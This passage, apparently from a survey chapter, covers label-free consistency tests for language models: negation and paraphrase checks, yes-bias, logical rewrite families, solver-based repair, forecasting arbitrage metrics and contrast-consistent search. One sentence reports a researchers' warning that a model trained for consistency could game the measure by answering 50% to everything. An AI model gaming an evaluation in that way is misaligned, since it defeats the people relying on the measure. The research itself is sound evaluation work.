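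Some studies check their paraphrases much better than others. Romanou and colleagues had a language model judge 100 examples of every kind of change on every benchmark, and had three experts read samples of the riskiest kinds. They report that 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. Lunardi and colleagues found that the share of questions with a single consistent answer fell steadily as they added paraphrases, and took this as indirect evidence that the paraphrases were varied but faithful. But adding paraphrases can never raise that share, even if the paraphrases are bad. Their instructions also told the paraphrasing model to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". HellaSwag, one of their benchmarks, asks which of four continuations fits an opening passage. A paraphrase that finishes the passage's last sentence could change which continuation fits, so a model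 that changed its answer might be right both times.

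## Negation and logical links between questions

A model that answers Yes to every question passes every paraphrase test, because it answers Yes to the paraphrases as well. To catch it, a tester needs two questions whose correct answers must differ, and the easiest way to get the second is to negate the first. Negation is one of several logical relations that testers use to link yes-or-no questions. In this table, p, q and r stand for statements that are either true or false.

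| Relation | Rule | Answers that clash |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Exactly one of p and not-p is true | "Is an albatross an organism?" Yes. "Is an albatross not an organism?" Yes. |
| Implication | If p implies q and p is true, q is true | "Is this material iron?" Yes. "Is this material metal?" No. |
| Contraposition | "If p, then q" and "if not q, then not p" are true or false together | "If it is raining, the ground is wet." True. "If the ground is not wet, it is not raining." False. |
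| Conjunction | "p and q" is true exactly when both parts are | "Are Lyon and Lille both in France?" Yes. "Is Lille in France?" No. |
| Transitivity | If p implies q and q implies r, p implies r | "Is a sparrow a bird?" Yes. "Does a bird have feet?" Yes. "Does a sparrow have feet?" No. |

Two of these clashes occurred in actual models. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 2 70B answered "true" to both albatross questions, and that Macaw, a question-answering model from 2021, gave the sparrow answers.

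A model that answers Yes to every question, or No to every question, satisfies every rule in the table except negation. For a model that gives probabilities, negation requires the probabilities it assigns to a statement and its negation to add up to 1. Contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for truth in a model's internal states, builds on the same requirement.

### Counting the Yes answers

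Some real models answer Yes to almost everything. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". Some of the inferences are valid, and others are invalid but tempting. For example, if two people will each probably come to a party, it doesn't follow that both probably will. If each has a 60% chance of coming, independently of the other, the chance that both come is 36%.

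Qwen3 0.6B scored 54.8% overall, but it got about 94% right when the correct answer was Yes and under 10% when it was No. Hasan and colleagues use the lower of these two figures to measure competence, and only 9 of the 29 models scored above the 50% expected from guessing on this measure. The researchers switched off reasoning wherever they could, so the models might do better with it on.

That measure requires labels, but a tester can detect the same bias by counting Yes answers. If the questions come in opposite pairs, a consistent model answers Yes exactly once per pair. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models on questions about legal texts in several phrasings, including "Do you agree…?" and "Do you disagree…?". Across 3,394 such pairs in English, Llama 3.3 70B answered Yes 4,414 times, so it must have answered Yes to both questions in at least 1,020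 pairs, or 30%. For three other models the minimum was between 20% and 28%, while GPT-4o's answers were split almost evenly between Yes and No.

Braun draws the opposite conclusion from these counts, that models lean towards answering No in English regardless of what No means. Braun compares how often the models answered No to the "disagree" question with how often they chose the second of two options in a neutral question. But answering No to "Do you disagree?" corresponds to choosing the first option, and all five models answered No less often than they chose the first option in the neutral question.

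The lean towards Yes or No can also depend on how the tester reads the answers. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), when answers were taken from the probabilities of the first word, the model answered No to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, and Yes to both in 4. When the model wrote out a probability instead, it favoured Yes for both in 47 pairs and No for both in 10.

### Families of rewrites

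Gu and Chen's 350 families of questions allow comparisons between logical operations. The base questions fall into seven categories of 50, such as syllogisms and nested negation. One base question gives the rule that the ground is wet whenever it rains, states that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The contrapositive version replaces the rule with "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining." A double negation asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet. Neither rewrite changes the answer, but a "negation flip", which asks whether the ground is not wet, reverses it. Rewrites in the passive voice do not change the logic and serve as a control.

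In the table below, family consistency again requires all five answers to be right. Each of the last four columns covers one rewrite and gives the percentage of families in which the model got both the base question and that rewrite right.

| Model | Base accuracy | Family consistency | Contra-positive | Double negation | Negation flip | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 98.7 |
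| GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 92.3 | 99.0 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but it got all five questions right in only 60.3% of families. The percentages imply that it got 4 of the 350 base questions and roughly 155 of the 1,400 rewrites wrong, or about 9% of all its answers. The family score is much lower because one error is enough to fail a family, and the errors were spread over 139 families, usually one to a family. If each answer had a 91% chance of being right, independently of the others, all five would be right in 0.91⁵ ≈ 62% of families, close to the 60.3% Gu and Chen observed.

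A tester without labels could have found 135 of the 139 failed families, because their answers contradicted each other. In each of them, the model answered the base question correctly and at least one rewrite incorrectly. Counting one error for each of these families gives a lower bound on the error rate of 135/1,750, or 7.7%, which is close to the true rate. The bound is close only because the model seldom made two mistakes in the same family.

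GPT-5.4-mini failed on the contrapositive rewrites in 80 of 290 families and on the passive ones in 4 of 300. But the contrapositive category also includes double negations. For the question of whether cats are mammals, the "contrapositive" asks whether someone who claimed that cats are not mammals would be incorrect. The 72.4% pass rate therefore doesn't measure contraposition alone.

Reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini a great deal but left GPT-5.4 at 86.6%. GPT-5.4's family consistency rose from 50% to 94% on nested negation but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some", and the two changes cancelled out. With reasoning on, the model answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of those 250 "all" and "some" questions, and that answer never matched the label.

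Gu and Chen attribute this to excessive caution. Some of the answers may be defensible if the questions involve inferring "some" from "all". In modern logic, "All unicorns are white" doesn't imply that any unicorn exists, so it doesn't imply that some unicorn is white.

### Negating an open question

A tester can also negate questions that don't have a yes-or-no answer. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) pairs questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with "What is not the capital of Spain?". The second has countless correct answers, which would make an answer key awkward, but the difference relation only requires that the two answers differ. A model that answers Madrid both times is wrong on the second question, and one that answers Barcelona both times is wrong on the first.

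Yoon and colleagues built 105,048 pairs of original and negated questions from six existing benchmarks covering facts, logical reasoning and images. They negated the questions with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", and counted only cases where the model had answered the original correctly. The eight models gave the same answer to the negated question in 37–71% of these cases, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna at 52%. When a model did change its answer, the new one was nearly always the right kind of thing, such as another city.

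*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports a similar gap for six base models, which scored 89–97% on positive prompts and 53–64% on negated ones.

Models repeated the original answer more often when they were confident of it. Yoon and colleagues traced this to how the models process negation internally. The word "not" weakens the retrieval of the original answer and strengthens a default answer of the same kind, such as Paris for capitals. If the original answer, such as Madrid, has strong enough support, the model still gives it. The method also fails more often when the default answer is the original answer.

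A repeated answer is therefore poor evidence that the original answer was wrong. Models tend to be more confident when they are right, so most of the answers the probe flags may be correct.

It is also unclear how many of the repeats are failures to process negation. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a reader could reasonably take the "not" for a mistake. Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to check that each question was grammatical, unambiguous and a negation of the whole original, but they deliberately kept questions that merely sounded odd. Luna rejected 17% of the candidates, mostly because "never" had added a reference to time. It also judged the models' answers, including its own. On a sample of another model's answers, its judgments about repetition matched human annotators' 98% of the time.

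### When "not" invites agreement

Negated yes-or-no questions can mislead in a different way. "Is it not correct that whales are mammals?" is a formal version of "Isn't it correct that whales are mammals?", and most people would answer Yes, meaning it is correct. Someone who takes the "not" literally would answer No to mean the same thing. Both know whales are mammals, but if a test is scored on the literal reading, the first person's answer counts as wrong.

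Hasan and colleagues measured the effect by asking the same questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and with "not correct" or "not valid". Average accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". Some models changed far more:

| Model | Accuracy with prefix | Accuracy with "not" | Yes answers with prefix | Yes answers with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
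| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 9.9% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 26.1% | 25.9% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

Sonnet 4.6's accuracy of 17.5% on yes-or-no questions is much worse than guessing. If the questions are read as invitations to agree, every label reverses and its accuracy becomes 82.5%, slightly better than its score with the prefix. Opus 4.7's becomes 79.2% and Gemma's 86.3%. These models apparently followed the logic about as well as before but interpreted the question differently. This doesn't explain the results for DeepSeek-R1 32B, which answered Yes almost every time in both wordings.

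The explanation doesn't account for all the results. "Does it not follow that…?" had the lowest accuracy of any wording in the study, at 29.2%, but accuracy reached 56.5% with "Is it not probable that…?", which can invite agreement just as easily. The models also did well on Gu and Chen's negation flips, which include questions such as "Is the ground not wet?".

The albatross example has the same weakness. A model that answers "true" to "Is an albatross not an organism?" may mean that an albatross is an organism, which would make the contradiction a false alarm. "Is it false that an albatross is an organism?" is a safer wording. In Hasan and colleagues' tests, "Is it false that…?" had the highest accuracy of the negated wordings, at 58.4%.

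### Repairing contradictions with a solver

Once a tester has found contradictions, a program can try to remove them by changing some of the answers. An early system of this kind was BeliefBank, which Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, built around Macaw. It works in three steps:

1. Collect Macaw's yes-or-no answers about an animal or plant, with its confidence in each.
2. Add rules that connect the answers, such as "a dog has a tail" or "nothing is both a bird and a fish". Each rule has a weight.
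3. Let a solver find the set of answers with the lowest total cost,

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{\text{changed answers}} c_i + \sum_{\text{broken rules}} w_j,$$

where $c_i$ is the model's confidence in answer i and $w_j$ is the weight of rule j. Computer scientists call this a weighted MaxSAT problem.

Take three statements: a whale is a mammal, a whale is a fish, and a whale has gills. Only the first is true. Suppose there are two rules, that nothing is both a mammal and a fish and that every fish has gills, and that breaking either costs 1. Model A says Yes to mammal (confidence 0.9), Yes to fish (0.6) and No to gills (0.8). Model B says No to mammal (0.8), Yes to fish (0.9) and No to gills (0.6). The costs of all eight possible sets of answers are:

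| Mammal | Fish | Gills | Cost for model A | Cost for model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | **0.6** | 1.7 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| No | No | No | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1.7 | **0.6** |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No | Yes | No | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| No | No | Yes | 2.3 | 1.5 |

Model A's answers break both rules. Changing the fish answer repairs both for a penalty of only 0.6 and leaves all three answers correct. Model B's answers break only the rule about gills. Model B is more confident that a whale is a fish than that it has no gills, so the repair with the lowest penalty is to change the gills answer. The solver therefore changes model B's only correct answer, which leaves its answers consistent but all wrong.

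Kassner and colleagues saw the solver both fix and introduce errors. Macaw classified a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver correctly rejected "vertebrate". But it also changed Macaw's correct answer that a rat is not a cat, because several weak rules, based on facts such as rats having tails and catching mice, together outweighed a strong one.

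Overall, the solver raised Macaw's F1 from 69% to 86%. Before the solver was applied, most of Macaw's errors were false Yes answers, such as answering Yes to the statement that a poodle is a bathroom. Macaw answered Yes to about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of its Yes answers were correct. Many of the false ones contradict other answers under rules that two categories exclude each other, so much of the gain probably came from correcting a bias towards Yes.

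The test also favoured the method, because Kassner and colleagues labelled some facts by hand and derived others from the same rules that the solver enforces. They also needed 1,072 labelled facts to set the weights.

Writing the rules by hand is slow. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a second model to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Its system, ConCoRD, can also choose among several candidate answers to an open question. In the paper's example, the first model's most probable answer is Tbilisi for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The second model detects the contradiction, and the solver replaces Tbilisi with Kabul, the first model's next most probable answer for Afghanistan.

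Such a system can wrongly reject a true belief that has many consequences. If a model accepts that a sparrow is a bird but wrongly denies several things that follow from it, rejecting that belief may carry a smaller penalty than correcting each denial. Mitchell and colleagues reduced this risk by favouring solutions in which both the belief and its consequences are true, and accuracy improved.

ConCoRD raised the F1 of the smaller of two Macaw models from 0.831 to 0.914 on BeliefBank's questions. When the solver used BeliefBank's own rules instead of the estimated ones, F1 reached only 0.862, although the answers satisfied more of BeliefBank's rules (93.4% versus 92.0%).

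## Consistency of probabilities and other numerical judgements

Two numerical answers can disagree by any amount, unlike yes-or-no answers, which either contradict each other or don't. If a model gives a candidate a 48% chance of winning in one conversation and a 50% chance in the next, at least one figure is wrong, but few users would care. A tester who compares numbers therefore has to measure how far the answers depart from the relation they should satisfy and decide how large a violation to tolerate.

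Tests of whether a model's probabilities are consistent need a tolerance, because almost every comparison fails without one. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) estimated how strongly 12 open models believed simple statements, such as that Surat is in India, both alone and given that another statement was true. The estimates came from classifiers trained to read the models' internal states. For every model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs of statements obeyed the rules of probability exactly. But the typical adjustment needed to make a pair obey them was only 1.5 percentage points per probability for the locations of cities, 5.2 for the medical uses of drugs and 6.2 for the definitions of words. An exact test would have missed this difference between subjects because nearly every pair would have failed. Some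 of the inconsistency may come from the classifiers rather than the models.

### A chess engine stronger than its examiners

Fluri and colleagues' chess experiment shows how much the choice of tolerance matters. Besides turning and reflecting boards, they ran three more checks on Leela Chess Zero, using 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games:

- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change who is winning.
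- **Mirroring.** Swapping White's and Black's set-ups produces an equivalent position with the colours exchanged.
- **Recommended moves.** Leela's score already assumes the best play from both sides, so it should barely change after Leela's own recommended move.

The rule for recommended moves holds only approximately. The outcome becomes less uncertain as a game nears its end, so even a perfect score can drift by about 1/N per move, where N is the number of moves left, counting both players' moves. With 40 left, that is 0.025, and Fluri and colleagues did not count such small changes as failures. On Leela's scale from −1 to 1, the score changed by more than each threshold in these shares of positions:

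| Check | Positions | Above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning and reflecting | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Leela misjudges one recommended move in five or about one in 3,000, depending on the threshold for counting an error. The rare cases are serious. In one, from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move it gave Black no chance, because the move let White go for checkmate.

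Leela evaluates a position by searching through possible continuations. Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 steps, cut the failures on recommended moves by a factor of only 3 at the lowest threshold and at most 6.6 at higher ones.

Fluri and colleagues also searched for failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the positions with the largest gaps, recombines them and alters them slightly. They tested it and random sampling on 50,000 positions each, with Leela set to 1,600 steps. The genetic algorithm found gaps above 0.75 in 0.09% of positions (about 45), compared with 0.01% (about 5) for random sampling. However, it found fewer gaps above 0.05 (8.9% against 15.0%). The genetic algorithm is good for finding the worst failures, but its results don't estimate how often Leela errs in ordinary play.

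An amateur can catch a superhuman engine in a mistake this way, but can't infer from the number of failures how well the engine plays. Fluri and colleagues tuned two versions of Stockfish, another superhuman engine, to match Leela's playing strength. Playing the recommended move changed the score by more than 0.25 in 5.1% of positions for the version that evaluates boards with a neural network, and in 1.6% for the version that uses handcrafted rules. The rule-based version needed a much longer search to play equally well, and that search probably made it more consistent.

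### Forecasts as prices

Fluri and colleagues also tested forecasts. In 2023, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its negation added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 10.9% of pairs. Its forecasts also broke Bayes' rule, which connects the probability of A given B with that of B given A, by more than the tolerance in 58.8% of cases. These two percentages aren't comparable, because the study used a different formula for each rule to measure the size of a violation.

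*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures every violation in the same unit, the profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning a presidential election. The forecasts serve as prices, so a ticket that pays $1 if a party wins costs 60 cents. A trader who sells the model one ticket for each party collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, since at most one party can win, so the trader makes at least 20 cents.

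A Dutch book is a set of bets with a guaranteed profit. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) bases a label-free test on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a trader can make a Dutch book against a set of forecasts exactly when no probability distribution fits all of them.

If prices never moved, the trader could repeat the bets forever and make unlimited profit from any inconsistency. Paleka and colleagues therefore assume that each bet moves the price. A trader who moves the price of an event from $p_0$ to $p$ earns $\ln(p/p_0)$ if the event happens and $\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$ if it doesn't. The arbitrage metric is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

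Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. The trader moves the prices to $p$ and $1-p$, which add up to 1. The total profit on the two questions is

$$\ln\frac{p}{0.5} + \ln\frac{p}{0.4} \;\text{ if the event happens,} \qquad \ln\frac{1-p}{0.5} + \ln\frac{1-p}{0.6} \;\text{ if it doesn't.}$$

The guaranteed profit is highest when the two amounts are equal, which happens at $p \approx 0.45$. The trader then earns about 0.01 either way. For any forecasts $F(x)$ and $F(\neg x)$ of an event and its negation, the same calculation gives

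$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{F(x)\,(1-F(\neg x))} + \sqrt{(1-F(x))\,F(\neg x)}\right).$$

Paleka and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.01, so this pair narrowly fails. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.51 score about 0.0001 and pass.

The metric also depends on where on the scale a gap occurs. Forecasts of 0.89 for an event and 0.01 for its negation add up to 0.1 less than 1, and forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 0.1 more, but the first pair scores 0.057, almost six times as much as the second. A 1% chance of the negation implies odds of 99 to 1 on the event, while a forecast of 89% implies odds of about 8 to 1.

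A second metric accounts for noise by comparing the model with a hypothetical forecaster that simulates the future 400 times and reports how often an event occurs. That forecaster's answers would vary a little by chance, and the metric expresses the model's inconsistency in standard deviations of that variation. The researchers chose the tolerance so that forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.59 for its negation just pass.

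### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

The standard measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast for question i, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

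Paleka and colleagues compared the two measures on models from 2024, with and without written reasoning. One set of questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and the other from news articles. In the table, F(Q | P) is the forecast for Q given that P happens, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The last two columns give the correlation between a forecaster's average violation, measured by arbitrage, and its Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

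| Check | Rule | Forecasting sites | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | $F(P) + F(\neg P) = 1$ | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | $F(P) = F(Q)$ if P and Q are equivalent | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | $F(P) \le F(Q)$ if P implies Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | $F(P) + F(Q) = F(P \vee Q) + F(P \wedge Q)$ | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | $\max(F(P)+F(Q)-1,\,0) \le F(P \wedge Q) \le \min(F(P), F(Q))$ | 0.68 | 0.54 |
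| Or | $\max(F(P), F(Q)) \le F(P \vee Q) \le \min(1,\, F(P)+F(Q))$ | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | $F(P \vee Q) = F(P) + F(\neg P \wedge Q)$ | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | $F(P)\,F(Q \mid P) = F(P \wedge Q)$ | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | $F(P)\,F(Q \mid P)\,F(R \mid P \wedge Q) = F(P \wedge Q \wedge R)$ | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | $F(P) = F(P \mid Q)\,F(Q) + F(P \mid \neg Q)\,(1-F(Q))$ | 0.20 | −0.11 |
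| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Only the two checks on conditional probabilities correlated strongly with accuracy on both sets. The negation check, which is the easiest to run, had a correlation of 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other. These figures come from at most 14 forecasters, many of them the same model with and without reasoning. With 14 independent forecasters, a measured correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true correlation from about 0.1 to 0.86.

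Better models may simply be better at both forecasting and consistency. As a rough test, Paleka and colleagues correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. The correlation was 0.55 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 for questions from the news. The conditional checks correlated more strongly with the Brier scores, so they probably measure something more specific than general ability.

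### Making a forecaster consistent

If consistent forecasters are more accurate, perhaps correcting a forecaster's inconsistencies would make it more accurate too. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a system they call ArbitrageForecaster, which works in three steps:

1. Write one or more questions that a chosen check connects to the original question, such as its negation.
2. Ask the base model for a forecast on each question.
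3. Work out the prices to which the trader would move these forecasts, and return the one for the original question.

If the base model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6, the system returns 0.45 for the event. The system's forecasts can still be inconsistent with each other, because it compares each question with a different partner. For example, suppose the base model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. The system then returns about 0.55 for the original question and 0.65 for its paraphrase.

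The researchers therefore applied the procedure to its own output, up to four times. Four rounds with all ten checks would have cost about $2,500 per question, so they tried only three of the checks, using GPT-4o mini as the base model. For the expected-evidence check, they made four corrections in a row, each with a new related question. The table shows the average violations and the Brier score on the news questions. Each of the last four columns gives the results for a forecaster corrected on the checks named in the column heading.

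| | No correction | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and paraphrase | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Conditional | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| All ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
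| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Every correction greatly reduced violations of the check it targeted, but the effects on other checks and on accuracy varied. Correcting for negation cut negation violations by a factor of nine but doubled violations of the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate. Correcting for both negation and paraphrase nearly eliminated both kinds of violation, but accuracy again got worse. The paraphrase and expected-evidence corrections improved accuracy slightly, perhaps because they average several forecasts. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reliably improve either accuracy or the checks it doesn't target.

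Fluri and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2023. Telling GPT-4 to answer each question together with its opposite reduced large negation violations from 10.9% to 2.9% of pairs, but large paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

The loss of accuracy may seem impossible, since the trader's guaranteed profit is itself an improvement in forecasting. The market pays according to the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, which is another standard measure of accuracy. But the guarantee covers only the total over all the questions in the group. In the example with 0.5 and 0.6, the changes are:

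| | Event, 0.5 → 0.45 | Negation, 0.6 → 0.55 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | −0.107 | +0.117 | +0.010 |
| Event doesn't happen | +0.096 | −0.086 | +0.010 |

The user sees only the forecast for the original question, and that forecast can lose ten times as much accuracy as the pair gains. If a model forecasts negated questions worse than ordinary ones, the correction will tend to pull its better forecasts towards its worse ones.

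A model with more information about elections will probably give forecasts that are both more accurate and more consistent. Adjusting a model's forecasts to make them consistent adds no such information, so the correlation between consistency and accuracy across models doesn't imply that the adjustment should improve accuracy. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks perfectly and has a Brier score of 0.25. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to be consistent could exploit the consistency measure in this way.

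Improving accuracy seems to improve consistency. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Chandak and colleagues, who trained a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions. The model's arbitrage violations fell, although the training didn't target them.

### Corrections to a stronger forecaster

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to correct forecasts from GPT-5.1, which had access to news searches. They added about six related questions to each of 1,587 original questions, such as the negation or a stricter version (a candidate winning by at least 5% instead of 1%). They also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to revise the forecasts after reading GPT-5.1's reasoning for the whole group of related questions. The training rewarded accuracy on questions with known outcomes and penalised inconsistency. The table shows the change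 from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, where "violations" means violations of the rules that require probabilities to add up to 1.

| Method | Brier score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that makes the group consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile the group | +4.0% | −100% |
| Averaging ten forecasts for each question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
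| Trained model, no penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained model, no access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |

Perfect consistency brought little or no gain in accuracy. The trained model did best, but removing the penalty for inconsistency made no clear difference to its accuracy (the gap between −9.3% and −9.7% is well within chance). Most of its gain depended on reading the reasoning, and it needed known outcomes as labels. Its advantage over averaging ten forecasts was not statistically significant.

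Yuan and colleagues use an example to explain why making forecasts consistent isn't enough. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, which can't both be right. The smallest correction sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already correct, and the correction makes it 5 points too high.

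### Testing many forecasts at once

How inconsistent current forecasters appear depends on the test. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models already handle mutually exclusive and nested events reliably. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used a more thorough test and found widespread inconsistency. They asked 15 models 14 separate questions about a stock's next-day return, for 100 combinations of stock and date. They then computed the best Dutch book against all 14 forecasts together, rather than checking one rule at a time, and limited the trader's total stake to 1.

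In one case, a model gave a 40% chance that the return would fall in one range, 38.33% for the range next to it and 81.67% for the two combined. The probabilities for the separate ranges add up to only 78.33%. The trader makes a profit of 0.011, whatever the stock does, by buying a third of a ticket on each range and selling a third of a ticket on the combined range.

The average guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings on the two measures still agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although some models may have seen the outcomes in their training data.

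Small changes to the prompt had large effects on GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent of the 15 models. Some irrelevant remarks increased its inconsistency about tenfold, and one of the largest increases came from a remark that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%". Even mentioning that the user's phone battery was at 70% made a significant difference. Random variation was not the main cause, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions.

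When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the inconsistency almost disappeared. A model that sees the questions together can make its answers consistent, whether or not they are accurate. Most users ask one question at a time, so testers have to ask each question in a separate conversation to measure how consistent the answers users get will be.

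## Whether a consistent set of answers must be true

Suppose a tester asks a model n unrelated yes-or-no questions and the negation of each. Negation consistency requires only that the two answers in each pair differ, so 2ⁿ sets of answers pass and just one of them is entirely true. For ten questions, that is one set in 1,024.

Adding compound questions doesn't rule out any of the 1,024 sets of answers. A model's answers to p and q determine the consistent answer to "p and q", so each set can be extended without contradiction. To rule any of them out, the tester needs a relation that depends on facts about the world, such as that every bird is an animal. If the model is asked whether a creature is a bird and whether it is an animal, this relation excludes one of the four possible pairs of answers, that the creature is a bird but not an animal.

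### Four models and three relations

Let p be "Is Paris west of Berlin?" (Yes) and q be "Is Lisbon east of Madrid?" (No). The tester also asks a paraphrase of p, asks whether p is false, and asks whether p and q are both true. Four hypothetical models give these answers:

| Model | Answers to p, p reworded, not-p, q, "p and q" | Paraphrase | Negation | Conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Yes, Yes, No, No, No | passes | passes | passes |
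| Always "yes" | Yes, Yes, Yes, Yes, Yes | passes | fails | passes |
| Every answer inverted | No, No, Yes, Yes, Yes | passes | passes | fails |
| Coherent false theory | No, No, Yes, Yes, No | passes | passes | passes |

The inverted model fails because it answers No to p but Yes to "p and q". It would have passed if p and q had both been true (No to all three) or both false (Yes to all three), so one conjunction may not be enough to expose it.

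The last model has east and west swapped and reasons correctly from that error. Four of its five answers are wrong, but no two of them contradict each other. Asking whether the sun rises first in Paris or Berlin exposes the error only if the model has separately learned that the answer is Berlin. If it works out the answer from the swapped directions, it will say Paris and remain consistent.

### Contrast-consistent search

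Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, applied negation consistency to a model's internal states instead of its answers. A model may repeat a common human mistake even though its internal states distinguish the truth from the mistake. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) tries to find that distinction without labels:

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". One of the two texts is true.
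2. Record the model's internal states for each text. Subtract the average of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the words themselves matter less.
3. Train a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of internal states.

If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the values for the "Yes" and "No" texts, training minimises the average over all questions of

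$$\underbrace{\left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+, p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

The consistency term is zero when the two values add up to 1, so a classifier that always gives 0.5 would satisfy it. The confidence term penalises this, giving a loss of 0.25 for values of 0.5 and 0.5, compared with 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1.

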